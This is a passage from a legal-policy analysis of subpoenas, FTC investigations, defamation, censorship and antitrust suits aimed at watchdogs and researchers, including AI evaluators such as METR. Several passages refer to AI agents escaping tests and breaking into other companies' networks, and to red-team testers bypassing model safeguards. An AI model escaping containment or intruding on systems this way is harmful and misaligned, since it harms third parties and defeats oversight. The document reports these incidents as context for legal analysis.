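| Congressional subpoena | A committee, usually through its chair | The House can vote for contempt, and the Justice Department can prosecute |
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC, some other agencies and state attorneys general | The agency has to ask a court to enforce it |
| Subpoena in a private lawsuit | A lawyer for either side | The lawyer has to ask a judge to enforce it |
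| Public records request | Anyone, but only to a public body | The requester can sue the public body |

A civil investigative demand comes before any lawsuit and can require documents, written answers or testimony (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining civil investigative demand*).

A group that receives a demand, or has good reason to expect one, must stop deleting anything relevant, including chat messages and texts on personal phones. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Staff then collect the files, and lawyers read them to remove privileged advice and anything outside the request. An evaluator that has signed confidentiality agreements with AI companies may also have to tell those companies about the demand.

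Most of the cost of complying with a demand for documents is paying lawyers to read them. Suppose a group has 20 employees with 30,000 messages each, and a keyword search cuts the 600,000 messages to 60,000. A lawyer who reads 50 an hour needs 1,200 hours, which at $300 an hour costs $360,000. The group pays the same amount whether or not the messages show wrongdoing.

Who can read the documents depends largely on who demanded them, and whoever publishes them chooses the excerpts. A congressional committee can publish what it likes, and the Constitution protects its members from being sued over it. The FTC generally has to keep the documents it collects confidential, but it can use them in court and share them with Congress. Parties to a lawsuit can attach documents to public filings unless a judge seals them, and someone who obtains emails through a records request can post them online.

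### The House demands on universities

Jim Jordan's committee first asked Stanford to cooperate voluntarily, then issued a subpoena on 12 April 2023 that gave the university 16 days to comply. Among other things, the committee demanded every document or message between the Stanford Internet Observatory and any company about the "accuracy or truth of content". Because the Observatory studied false claims, this covered most of its dealings with the platforms.

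In a letter that June, the House Judiciary Committee explained why it suspected Stanford, citing Michael Shellenberger's testimony, a tweet by Matt Taibbi and the findings that the Missouri plaintiffs had asked their judge to adopt. The committee thus needed only public accusations, some of them badly wrong, to justify demanding private records.

Stanford produced some documents but withheld the tickets in which the Election Integrity Partnership had logged posts. In May, its lawyer told the committee that Stanford had the tickets but would not hand them over because they concerned only a student research project. Jordan correctly replied that officials and the platforms had used them too. He set a new deadline of 14 June and threatened enforcement. Stanford eventually handed over the tickets, which became the basis of the committee's November report.

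Stanford had little chance of getting a judge to block the subpoena. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that courts may not block a committee's subpoena if it falls within Congress's legitimate work. A target that objects normally has to refuse, risk a contempt vote and make its case as a criminal defendant. An individual convicted of contempt of Congress can be imprisoned for up to a year. In 2023 the Biden administration's Justice Department would have decided whether to prosecute, so the threat was weaker than it sounded. An AI safety group that defied a Republican committee under Trump could be less confident of avoiding prosecution.

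The committee also sent demands to the University of Washington, Clemson University and New York University. It questioned researchers in private, with a stenographer recording their answers. Kate Starbird of the University of Washington and Alex Stamos, the Stanford observatory's founder, gave interviews in June 2023. An interview is cheaper than a document search but riskier for the person answering, because lying to Congress is a crime even without an oath, and the committee keeps the transcript and can publish extracts. Jordan later accused Stanford of repeatedly making false or misleading statements to the committee, so the university's answers became a subject of the investigation.

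The demands continued after the observatory had shrunk to three employees. National Review's *House Republicans Aren’t Done Investigating Defunct Stanford ‘Misinformation’ Research Center* describes a June 2024 letter in which Jordan called the subpoena "continuing in nature" and said it covered any successor to the observatory. He asked whether anyone at Stanford would work with CISA or the FBI on election-related speech, or advise platforms to remove posts. A committee that suspected officials of censorship had good reason to ask both questions. But he also asked whether anyone at the university would support "monitoring, analysis, or research" of Americans' election-related speech before that year's election. Professors may lawfully study what people say about an election, so he was asking for a university's research plans without suggesting what would be wrong with them.

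### Records requests to state universities

Public records laws cover the University of Washington but not Stanford, which is private. Under Washington's law, requesters don't have to explain why they want a document. The university generally can't charge them for time spent searching, and a court can fine it up to $100 a day for each record it wrongly withholds. Critics of the Election Integrity Partnership sent the university many requests, which took up the time of Starbird and her colleagues.

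Public records laws let taxpayers see how the universities they fund operate, and reporters have used them to expose companies that quietly paid for favourable research. But one person can write a request in five minutes that takes a research group weeks to answer, and nothing stops a hundred people from doing so. Protection for unpublished academic work also varies by state. In 2014, Virginia's Supreme Court allowed the University of Virginia to withhold a climate scientist's emails, but professors in other states can't rely on that ruling.

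In AI safety, public records laws apply directly to research centres at state universities, such as those at Berkeley, and to CAISI, which is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. METR is a private nonprofit, so nobody can file a request with it, but people can request its emails from the public bodies it works with, which have their own disclosure laws. METR belongs to a consortium run by NIST and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force, and it works with the British and European AI offices. Exemptions for trade secrets and national security would protect some of METR's emails to these bodies, but they probably wouldn't cover an unguarded remark about a politician.

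### Media Matters and the FTC

In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported that X was showing large companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Advertisers left, and Musk sued. Stephen Miller urged state attorneys general to investigate the group, and two did, in Texas and Missouri. Federal judges in Washington blocked both investigations as probably retaliatory, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

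The FTC sent its own demand in May 2025, as part of an investigation into whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain sites. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, later listed what the agency wanted. It included:

- all communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation
- every study of advertising on social media that Media Matters had carried out, sponsored or commissioned
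- the data and code needed to repeat those studies
- regular financial statements and budgets

Media Matters sued in June. In August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the group would probably prove the FTC had acted with "retaliatory animus", and she temporarily barred the agency from enforcing its demand, as MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says* reported. In October the appeals court voted two to one against suspending her order. Two Obama appointees formed the majority and a Trump appointee dissented, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

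The judges heard the full appeal on 13 April 2026 and "tore into" the FTC's lawyer, according to *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand and asked to drop its appeal, telling the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, Media Matters at first planned to oppose the request and accused the agency of trying to avoid an adverse ruling. Media Matters has since declared a "complete and total victory".

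Media Matters escaped the demand, but the case took ten months. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said in a brief supporting the group that it had cut back its reporting and that other organisations had avoided working with it. Sooknanan's order could protect the group's files, but it couldn't make other organisations work with the group. If Media Matters was right about why the FTC withdrew, the agency gave up one demand to keep more freedom to issue others.

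### What a target has to prove

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for what they say. To win a retaliation case, a target must show that it said something the amendment protects, that the government took action that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was the reason. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

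Motive is usually the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove, because officials seldom write down that they want revenge. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, came unusually close. Reason (2026) recounts that when he sought the job, he boasted of "standing up" to "the radical left" and promised to prosecute collusion over advertising boycotts. He then hired several outspoken critics of Media Matters. In the FTC's favor, Rijo notes that it sent demands to 17 firms in the same investigation, which makes it harder to argue that the agency invented the inquiry to hurt one enemy. The appeals court stressed the "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts" of the case. The demand might have survived if the chairman had said less in public or the agency's lawyers had contested the evidence earlier.

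A target also needs a court that will hear its challenge in time. Normally it has to wait until the agency asks a judge to enforce the demand. The D.C. Circuit allows earlier First Amendment challenges to sweeping demands, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. The Supreme Court has since strengthened the argument for early challenges. In April 2026, in a case brought by an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, the justices unanimously recognised that a subpoena can itself cause First Amendment harm, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Media Matters promptly cited the decision (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). A liberal watchdog, a libertarian think tank, a conservative foundation and an anti-abortion charity therefore all want roughly the same rule, which makes it more likely to last.

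NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, is also fighting the FTC. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that in October 2026 appeals judges questioned the company's lawyer about what harm the agency's investigation had done. Defeating an investigation in court may not end the dispute. Techdirt, a site that strongly opposes Ferguson, reports that the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a court ruled that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment.

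In March 2026 Anthropic used the retaliation argument against the Defense Department, saying the government was punishing it for its public position on AI safety. The company had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that Anthropic would probably succeed and temporarily blocked the measures. She reasoned that if the department no longer trusted Claude, it could just have stopped using it. But in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

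Anthropic had been negotiating with the department, so it had a record of what each side said and when. It could also afford to sue in two courts at once. A small evaluator would have neither advantage, although it might find a free lawyer. Lin's reasoning should still help it, because it lets judges infer motive without a confession by asking whether the government's action fits the problem it claims to be solving.

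### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A private company, OpenAI, made the first demands on AI safety groups. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used that lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode and Tyler Johnston's Midas Project. Lawyers in a civil case can issue such subpoenas without asking a judge first.

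OpenAI's Jason Kwon said it looked suspicious that several groups had opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued, Zeff reported. Kwon wanted to know who funded them and whether they had coordinated. These were reasonable questions to put to Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. But OpenAI also asked Encode for communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, and it is hard to see how those would help decide a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home one evening. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring.

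Those are the contacts a watchdog most needs to protect, because a former employee who expects OpenAI to read their messages will probably not send any. Johnston also said insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute, a harm that would not appear in the court file. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

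A retaliation claim would not have helped the nonprofits, because OpenAI is a private company. They could object in writing, and OpenAI would then have to persuade a judge that it needed the documents. This protects recipients reasonably well against excessive requests, if they can pay someone to write the objection.

### The FTC investigation of AI companies

A year later, OpenAI received a demand itself. On 30 September 2026, the day after AI executives signed the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It was examining whether they had broken the FTC Act (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*).

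The act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception means misleading consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used the law against companies that failed to protect customers' data. It could argue that an AI developer advertised its models as safe while knowing that its safeguards didn't work. The harm to consumers is less obvious when an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network, but that company's users may have had data there.

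On 14 October the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

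On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but it named only Anthropic, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The news came on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned them that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

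A senior FTC official said on 30 September that the agency would issue formal demands to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. METR did not immediately comment. In mid-October, Curi's source said demands to third-party AI organisations would come later. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that METR had received one.

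It isn't clear whether the FTC is investigating METR or only wants evidence from it. News reports listed METR among the "AI labs", although it sells no AI model to consumers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) more accurately called it a safety watchdog. Reason points out that the FTC has no authority to regulate nonprofits, so METR would be an odd target for a consumer protection case. But the agency can seek documents from anyone who may hold relevant evidence, and METR very likely does, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both used it to investigate security incidents involving their agents.

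Being a witness could still hurt METR. Companies show it confidential material because they trust it to keep agreed secrets, and its files may contain some of what Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment. If the regulator can easily get those files, a company's lawyers may advise it to show METR less. Companies had less to fear when an evaluator's worst finding was likely to end up in a published report rather than with a regulator.

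### Telling oversight from pressure

The FTC had good reasons to investigate the developers. Their agents had broken into other companies' systems, House Democrats had asked many of the same questions in August, and eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands. The first demands also went to the two companies that had disclosed the incidents, and covered subjects an investigator would naturally want to know about.

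Other facts suggest pressure. A judge found that Ferguson's demand to Media Matters was probably retaliatory. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in September he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit development. His doubt is reasonable, since competitors who agree to slow down may also be protecting their profits. But it concerns the companies' politics, and the president who appointed him calls the danger a hoax. Ferguson also co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered companies to report incidents immediately. An official can sincerely want incidents reported and also enjoy making life difficult for Anthropic, and courts often deal with such mixed motives.

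The date the investigation began would help to tell the two apart, but the accounts conflict. The FTC told CBS News that it opened the investigation in the summer. A senior official told the *New York Post* that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago" but also before the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July, and those two statements are hard to reconcile. In the Milwaukee Sun's milder version, Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and the attack made them more urgent. An internal document that opened the investigation and named a specific incident would support the FTC, while one that predated the incidents and discussed the companies' campaign for a slowdown would support its critics.

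If Google, Meta and xAI had comparable incidents and received comparable demands, the case that Anthropic faced retaliation would be weak. So far the public knows that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to produce documents, and that Anthropic's executives have to testify along with unnamed people elsewhere. Curi thinks the focus on Anthropic appears to bear out its warning to investors. That conclusion may be premature while the other names are secret. The administration also had its own grievance by then, having accused Anthropic on 9 October of "fraudulent" use of government systems.

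For METR, the most useful evidence of an investigator's purpose would be the demand itself. An investigator who wants to know what an AI agent did would ask for test logs, incident reports and correspondence with the developer, but would have little use for the names of METR's donors, its contacts with journalists or its staff's links to effective altruism. The FTC asked Media Matters for budgets and for its conversations with third parties, and OpenAI asked the Midas Project whom it had talked to. If METR receives a similar demand, it will have a reason to go to court early, and it should publish the demand, which recipients are generally free to do.

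## Lawsuits over censorship, defamation and boycotts

An official can demand a group's files without proving anything against it, but a plaintiff who wants money or a court order must eventually prove that the defendant caused a legal injury. Most of the people who sued over online censorship couldn't. They still got some of what they wanted, because even a weak case can run for years, and one defendant settled on the plaintiff's terms after winning. An AI evaluator could answer most of the same claims well. It would be more vulnerable to a lawsuit if it broke a confidentiality agreement or helped rival developers agree to slow down.

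### Missouri v. Biden and Murthy v. Missouri

People who sue under the First Amendment because Facebook removed their posts have to connect the removal to a government official. The plaintiffs were Missouri, Louisiana, three doctors who objected to COVID-19 mask and vaccination requirements, a conservative pundit and a health activist, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory*. Judge Doughty accepted most of their case in July 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, limited his order to fewer officials but agreed that some had probably broken the law.

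The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 on 26 June 2024. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions (Howe, 2024, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had restricted similar posts before officials contacted them. Each plaintiff therefore had to show that a particular platform had acted against them because of a particular official. Jill Hines, the activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun to restrict her pages before most of its exchanges with the White House.

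The plaintiffs also had to show a risk of future harm because they wanted an injunction. But officials had largely stopped pressing the platforms by then, and even if a court ordered them to stop, the platforms could go on removing the same posts. The states also claimed a right to hear their citizens on social media but, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri*, failed to identify any speaker or topic they had been unable to follow.

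Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought Hines had shown enough to sue. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, quotes his view that officials had put "unrelenting pressure" on Facebook for months. He argued that the platform's earlier moderation did not rule out their influence. He was right that a company can have its own policy and still enforce it harder because the White House is angry. But users can rarely see what officials told a platform, and the platform itself has little reason to sue. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that the decision had made "backdoor censorship" much harder to challenge.

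The Court did not decide whether these officials had crossed the line between persuasion and coercion. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had unanimously reaffirmed that a regulator may not coerce companies into punishing someone's speech.

The Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction that August, and Doughty let the plaintiffs look for better evidence of standing. After Trump took office, the defendants adopted the plaintiffs' view. Two of the doctors left the case to work for the health department they had been suing. The settlement, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, forbids the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening to punish five platforms for failing to suppress protected speech. It covers only the plaintiffs' own posts and does not bind the White House or the FBI. Officials may still give platforms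 information that the companies are "free to use as they wish". Missouri's attorney general nevertheless presented the settlement as protection for the speech of the American people (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*). The government settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, in May 2026 (Justice Department, 2026).

### Hines v. Stamos

Hines and Jim Hoft, the founder of the website The Gateway Pundit, also sued the researchers in a class action that America First Legal filed on 2 May 2023. The defendants were Stanford, its Internet Observatory, the other partners in the Election Integrity Partnership and several individuals. America First Legal's lawyers called the research "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history". The plaintiffs argued that the researchers had acted jointly with the government,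 so the First Amendment applied to them even though they were private.

Doughty refused the defendants' request for private arbitration, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Arbitration of Suit Alleging Stanford Internet Observatory et al. Collaborated with*. In December 2024 he declined to dismiss the case and allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents. America First Legal announced this as a victory in *U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council, and Aspen Institute's*.

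The case failed because the documents did not support it. DiResta (2026) reports in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that Hines's content appeared in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. Nobody had reported her to Facebook. Hoft had more evidence, because nineteen tickets involved his site, and in some of them the researchers had recommended that platforms remove his posts. But the companies sometimes found no violation, and in one case Facebook had labelled the post hours before the researchers reported it. The files contained no message to Twitter about Hoft in the period before it suspended him in February 2021.

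Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. According to Masnick, Doughty first barred the plaintiffs from filing it again, then issued a second order that dropped the bar without explanation.

DiResta treats the ruling as a vindication. On coercion it is a strong one, because it came from the judge who had condemned the officials in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether researchers who work with officials can ever be liable as if they were the government. Courts sometimes hold private people responsible for joining officials in violating someone's rights, so Masnick goes slightly too far in thinking the case should have ended at once because academics can't censor anyone. But a plaintiff needs evidence of joint action, and exchanging information about rumours is poor evidence of it.

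DiResta says Stanford spent millions on the legal fight. She also says that Doughty, in his 2023 opinion against the officials, attributed to her a sentence she never said, and that she couldn't respond properly in public while he was hearing her own case.

### X against its critics

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the group reported that the platform had failed to remove racist, homophobic and antisemitic comments by paying subscribers. X alleged that the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts with automated tools, and had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Because X did not sue for defamation, it never had to prove the report false. It sought damages for the advertising revenue it had lost after the criticism.

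Judge Charles Breyer, in California, dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). At an earlier hearing, he told X's lawyer that lost advertising could count as damages only if it had been foreseeable when the group accepted the terms (MediaPost, *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*). X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. Another California judge rejected X's claims against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, partly because X had not shown how the scraping harmed it (MediaPost, *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*).

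X has done much better in its case against Media Matters. It sued in Texas in November 2023 for business disparagement, a claim for false statements that damage a company's trade. X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, but alleged that Media Matters had manufactured the pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and large brands and refreshing its feed until they appeared. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the suit in August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes the allegations are true, so O'Connor had not found that they were.

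Since then the two sides have fought over documents and courts:

- In February 2025 appeals judges worried that X's demand for donors' names could chill free speech, according to Brewer (2025), in *5th Circ. Questions X's Need For Watchdog's Donor Lists*.
- In July 2025 the Fifth Circuit told the Texas court to reconsider moving the case to California.
- In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit let X continue parallel suits in Ireland and Singapore, because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)).
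- In April 2026 a Texas judge ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer (2026), in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

After three years, no court appears to have decided whether the report misled anyone, and Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars. The location of the courts explains part of the contrast with the California case. California lets people sued over public speech ask for early dismissal and legal fees, and federal judges there apply that law. Texas has a similar law, but the Fifth Circuit held in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal court. A company that can choose where to sue can therefore affect how much its critic has to spend.

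### Advertisers and antitrust

X's third target was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a project of the World Federation of Advertisers that wrote shared definitions of content unsuitable for advertising. In August 2024, a month after rejoining GARM, X sued the federation and a group of large companies, accusing them of withholding billions of dollars in a coordinated boycott. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a winning plaintiff collects three times its losses. Two days after X sued, GARM announced that it was halting its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

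Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026, writing that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", according to Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for one of the defendants. A company that loses customers has an antitrust claim only if the loss comes from reduced competition. MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* explained that X had not alleged that the advertisers wanted to help one of its rivals or that they tried to stop other companies from advertising with it. The Cato Institute noted that Boyle therefore did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protects a boycott over content.

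The federation had won, but it settled in July 2026 while X's appeal was pending. It promised never to restart GARM "or a similar initiative", according to the World Federation of Advertisers' *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (2026). The other terms are secret.

X is still pursuing its case against ten advertisers, with the Justice Department's support (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). John Yun, a professor supporting X, argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026) that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a company, they harm that company directly, whether or not any of its competitors took part. The American Antitrust Institute takes no position on whether competition was harmed, but says the court should treat that question separately from whether X's losses are the kind the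 law covers. The advertisers have asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold the dismissal.

Merger review gave the government a way to restrict boycotts without winning such a case. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion, on the condition that Omnicom not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual clients could still tell Omnicom where they didn't want their ads to appear. A company anxious to close a deal will often accept such terms, so the government doesn't have to prove in court that a boycott happened.

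### Who could sue over a test result?

The developer is the obvious plaintiff. To win a defamation or disparagement case, it would have to prove that the evaluator published a false statement of fact. A well-known company would usually also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Masnick and Dark Helmet reported in *actual malice* that the Supreme Court left that rule in place in 2026 when it declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's appeal against CNN.

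Much of what evaluators publish is judgement, which is harder to attack as defamation. When METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support a conclusion about risk, it gave its reasons, and readers could disagree. Musk himself benefited from the law's protection of opinion in March 2026, when a Texas appeals court threw out a defamation case against him. The court held that an opinion based on assumed facts that are not themselves defamatory isn't enough for a claim, however unreasonable the opinion is (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Gets Defamation Suit Tossed After Man Wrongly Identified* (2026)).

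Older cases about product testing are even closer parallels. *Consumer Reports* wrote in 1970 that the sound of instruments through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine's publisher, because a badly chosen phrase did not prove that the reviewer had lied.

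Suzuki did better against the same publisher. The magazine had reported that the Suzuki Samurai tipped up too easily in sharp turns, and Suzuki alleged that the testers had changed the course after the car got through the usual one. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a jury could hear that claim. The parties settled two years later without any payment.

X's complaint about Media Matters is close to Suzuki's, and AI evaluators should take both seriously. Evaluators deliberately push models towards bad behaviour, because a weak attempt may miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for an attack in three of 1,000 attempts, all after testers had worked on it for a week. The evaluator has a good defence if it reports those numbers, but if it writes only "the model gives instructions for attacks", a hostile lawyer would want to show a jury what it left out.

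A favourable result could also lead to a suit. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal of approval on them. Someone injured by a model might similarly argue that they relied on an evaluator's assurance. Courts have limited such claims, especially against financial auditors, and evaluators rarely declare a model safe without qualification. But the argument becomes easier to make the more an evaluation under the White House accord looks like a certificate. No court appears to have applied either line of cases to an AI evaluator.

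The censorship theory looks weakest. If officials blocked a model and cited a METR test, a customer who lost access and sued METR would have to show that the officials acted because of METR, and that METR had done more than give them its findings. *Murthy* and *Hines* both make that difficult. A developer would find it much easier to sue the government, because the cause of its loss would be clear, as it was when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. CAISI is part of that department, so the First Amendment binds it directly.

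### Testing with permission and without it

Anyone can buy access to a commercial model and try to break its safeguards, but the terms of use often forbid such attempts unless the developer has promised a safe harbour for research. An evaluator such as METR usually works under an agreement with the developer, so it faces different legal claims.

| | Invited evaluator | Uninvited tester |
|---|---|---|
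| Attacks on safeguards | The agreement normally allows them | The terms of use often forbid them |
| Confidential material | The developer may share a lot | The tester usually has none |
| Developer's best claim | Breach of confidentiality or misuse of trade secrets | Breach of the terms of use |
| What the developer can do without suing | Redact the report or decline the next test | Close the account |

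A hacking claim against a tester who uses an ordinary paid account looks weak. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the law's reach again. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, and the judges concluded that Perplexity itself had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers (McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That ruling is of limited help to testers, because a tester who sends prompts to a model plainly does access the developer's service. The judges also left contract claims open and suggested that a more autonomous agent might be treated differently, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).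 A tester who uses someone else's password or gets into internal systems would face serious legal risk.

Breach of the terms is easier to prove, since the terms may prohibit attempts to bypass safeguards. But the developer would struggle to show a loss. It could claim the cost of investigating the account, but under Breyer's reasoning it probably couldn't recover sales lost because the findings were embarrassing. The Knight First Amendment Institute had urged that limit in the X case, arguing that companies should not use contract claims to collect damages for criticism. X's lost advertising was hard to foresee when its critic accepted the terms, but a critical report is easy to foresee when a well-known safety tester opens an account. The tester would then have to argue instead that true findings, rather than the breach, had driven customers away. No court appears to have ruled on that for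 AI models.

An invited evaluator faces little risk from either claim, but it has signed a confidentiality agreement, which courts readily enforce. If METR published something that Anthropic was entitled to redact, Anthropic could cite the specific clause METR had broken and perhaps show that a secret had reached competitors. The First Amendment would be a much weaker defence because METR had agreed to stay silent. An uninvited tester can publish everything it finds, but it may quickly lose access.

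### Safety agreements between competitors

Antitrust law is a bigger threat to AI safety commitments than it was to GARM. Advertisers don't compete with X, so Boyle could treat the boycott as customers taking their business elsewhere. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, they would be competitors limiting what they sell, and customers who had to wait or pay more would have suffered the kind of harm the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. Those customers or the Justice Department could sue. A chip supplier that lost orders would be more like X, and its chances of winning would improve if the Fifth Circuit accepted Yun's argument.

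If AI companies agreed to slow down, good intentions wouldn't be a defence against an antitrust suit. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The justices refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, which suggests their lawyers doubt that an agreement to slow down would be legal.

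Commitments that leave each company free to decide when to release a model are much easier to defend. The White House accord mostly does this, since it sets no common timetable. Courts would normally weigh the benefits of shared testing methods against any harm to competition. Even so, a plaintiff could try the theory that the Justice Department used in July 2025 to support an anti-vaccine group's suit against several news organisations. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.'s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets* (2025) reports that the department argued the Sherman Act protects "competition in information quality". A developer whose model was shut out by a common safety standard might claim that its rivals had agreed to suppress a different idea of what a good answer is. That claim would be tenuous, and no court appears to have ruled on any joint AI safety commitment.

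An evaluator could be sued if it helped organise the agreement. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), which Yun also cites, the Supreme Court held a mechanical engineers' society liable for a letter from one of its safety committees. The letter implied that a small company's boiler device was unsafe. The committee's vice-chairman worked for the company's main competitor and had helped arrange the inquiry that prompted the letter, which the competitor's salesmen then showed to customers. An evaluator that let one developer's employees help write the test for another developer's model would invite the same accusation. METR refuses money from AI companies, which helps, but it would also need to keep rivals' staff away from its verdicts and avoid passing one company's release plans to another.

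## Loss of money, staff and access

A funder or data supplier can stop a research group's work almost immediately, while a lawsuit takes years to wear the group down. From 2022 on, disinformation researchers lost data and company contacts as platforms cut back. In 2025 they also lost federal grants and the government offices they had worked with. AI safety relies much less on federal grants and more on a small number of rich donors and on AI companies, which let outsiders examine their models but can withdraw that access.

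### The National Science Foundation's cancelled grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the university research in the United States outside medicine. On 18 April 2025 it published a new statement of priorities, which is still on its page *Updates on priorities* (2025). That month it cancelled more than 400 grants worth around $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had been at the agency since 14 April.

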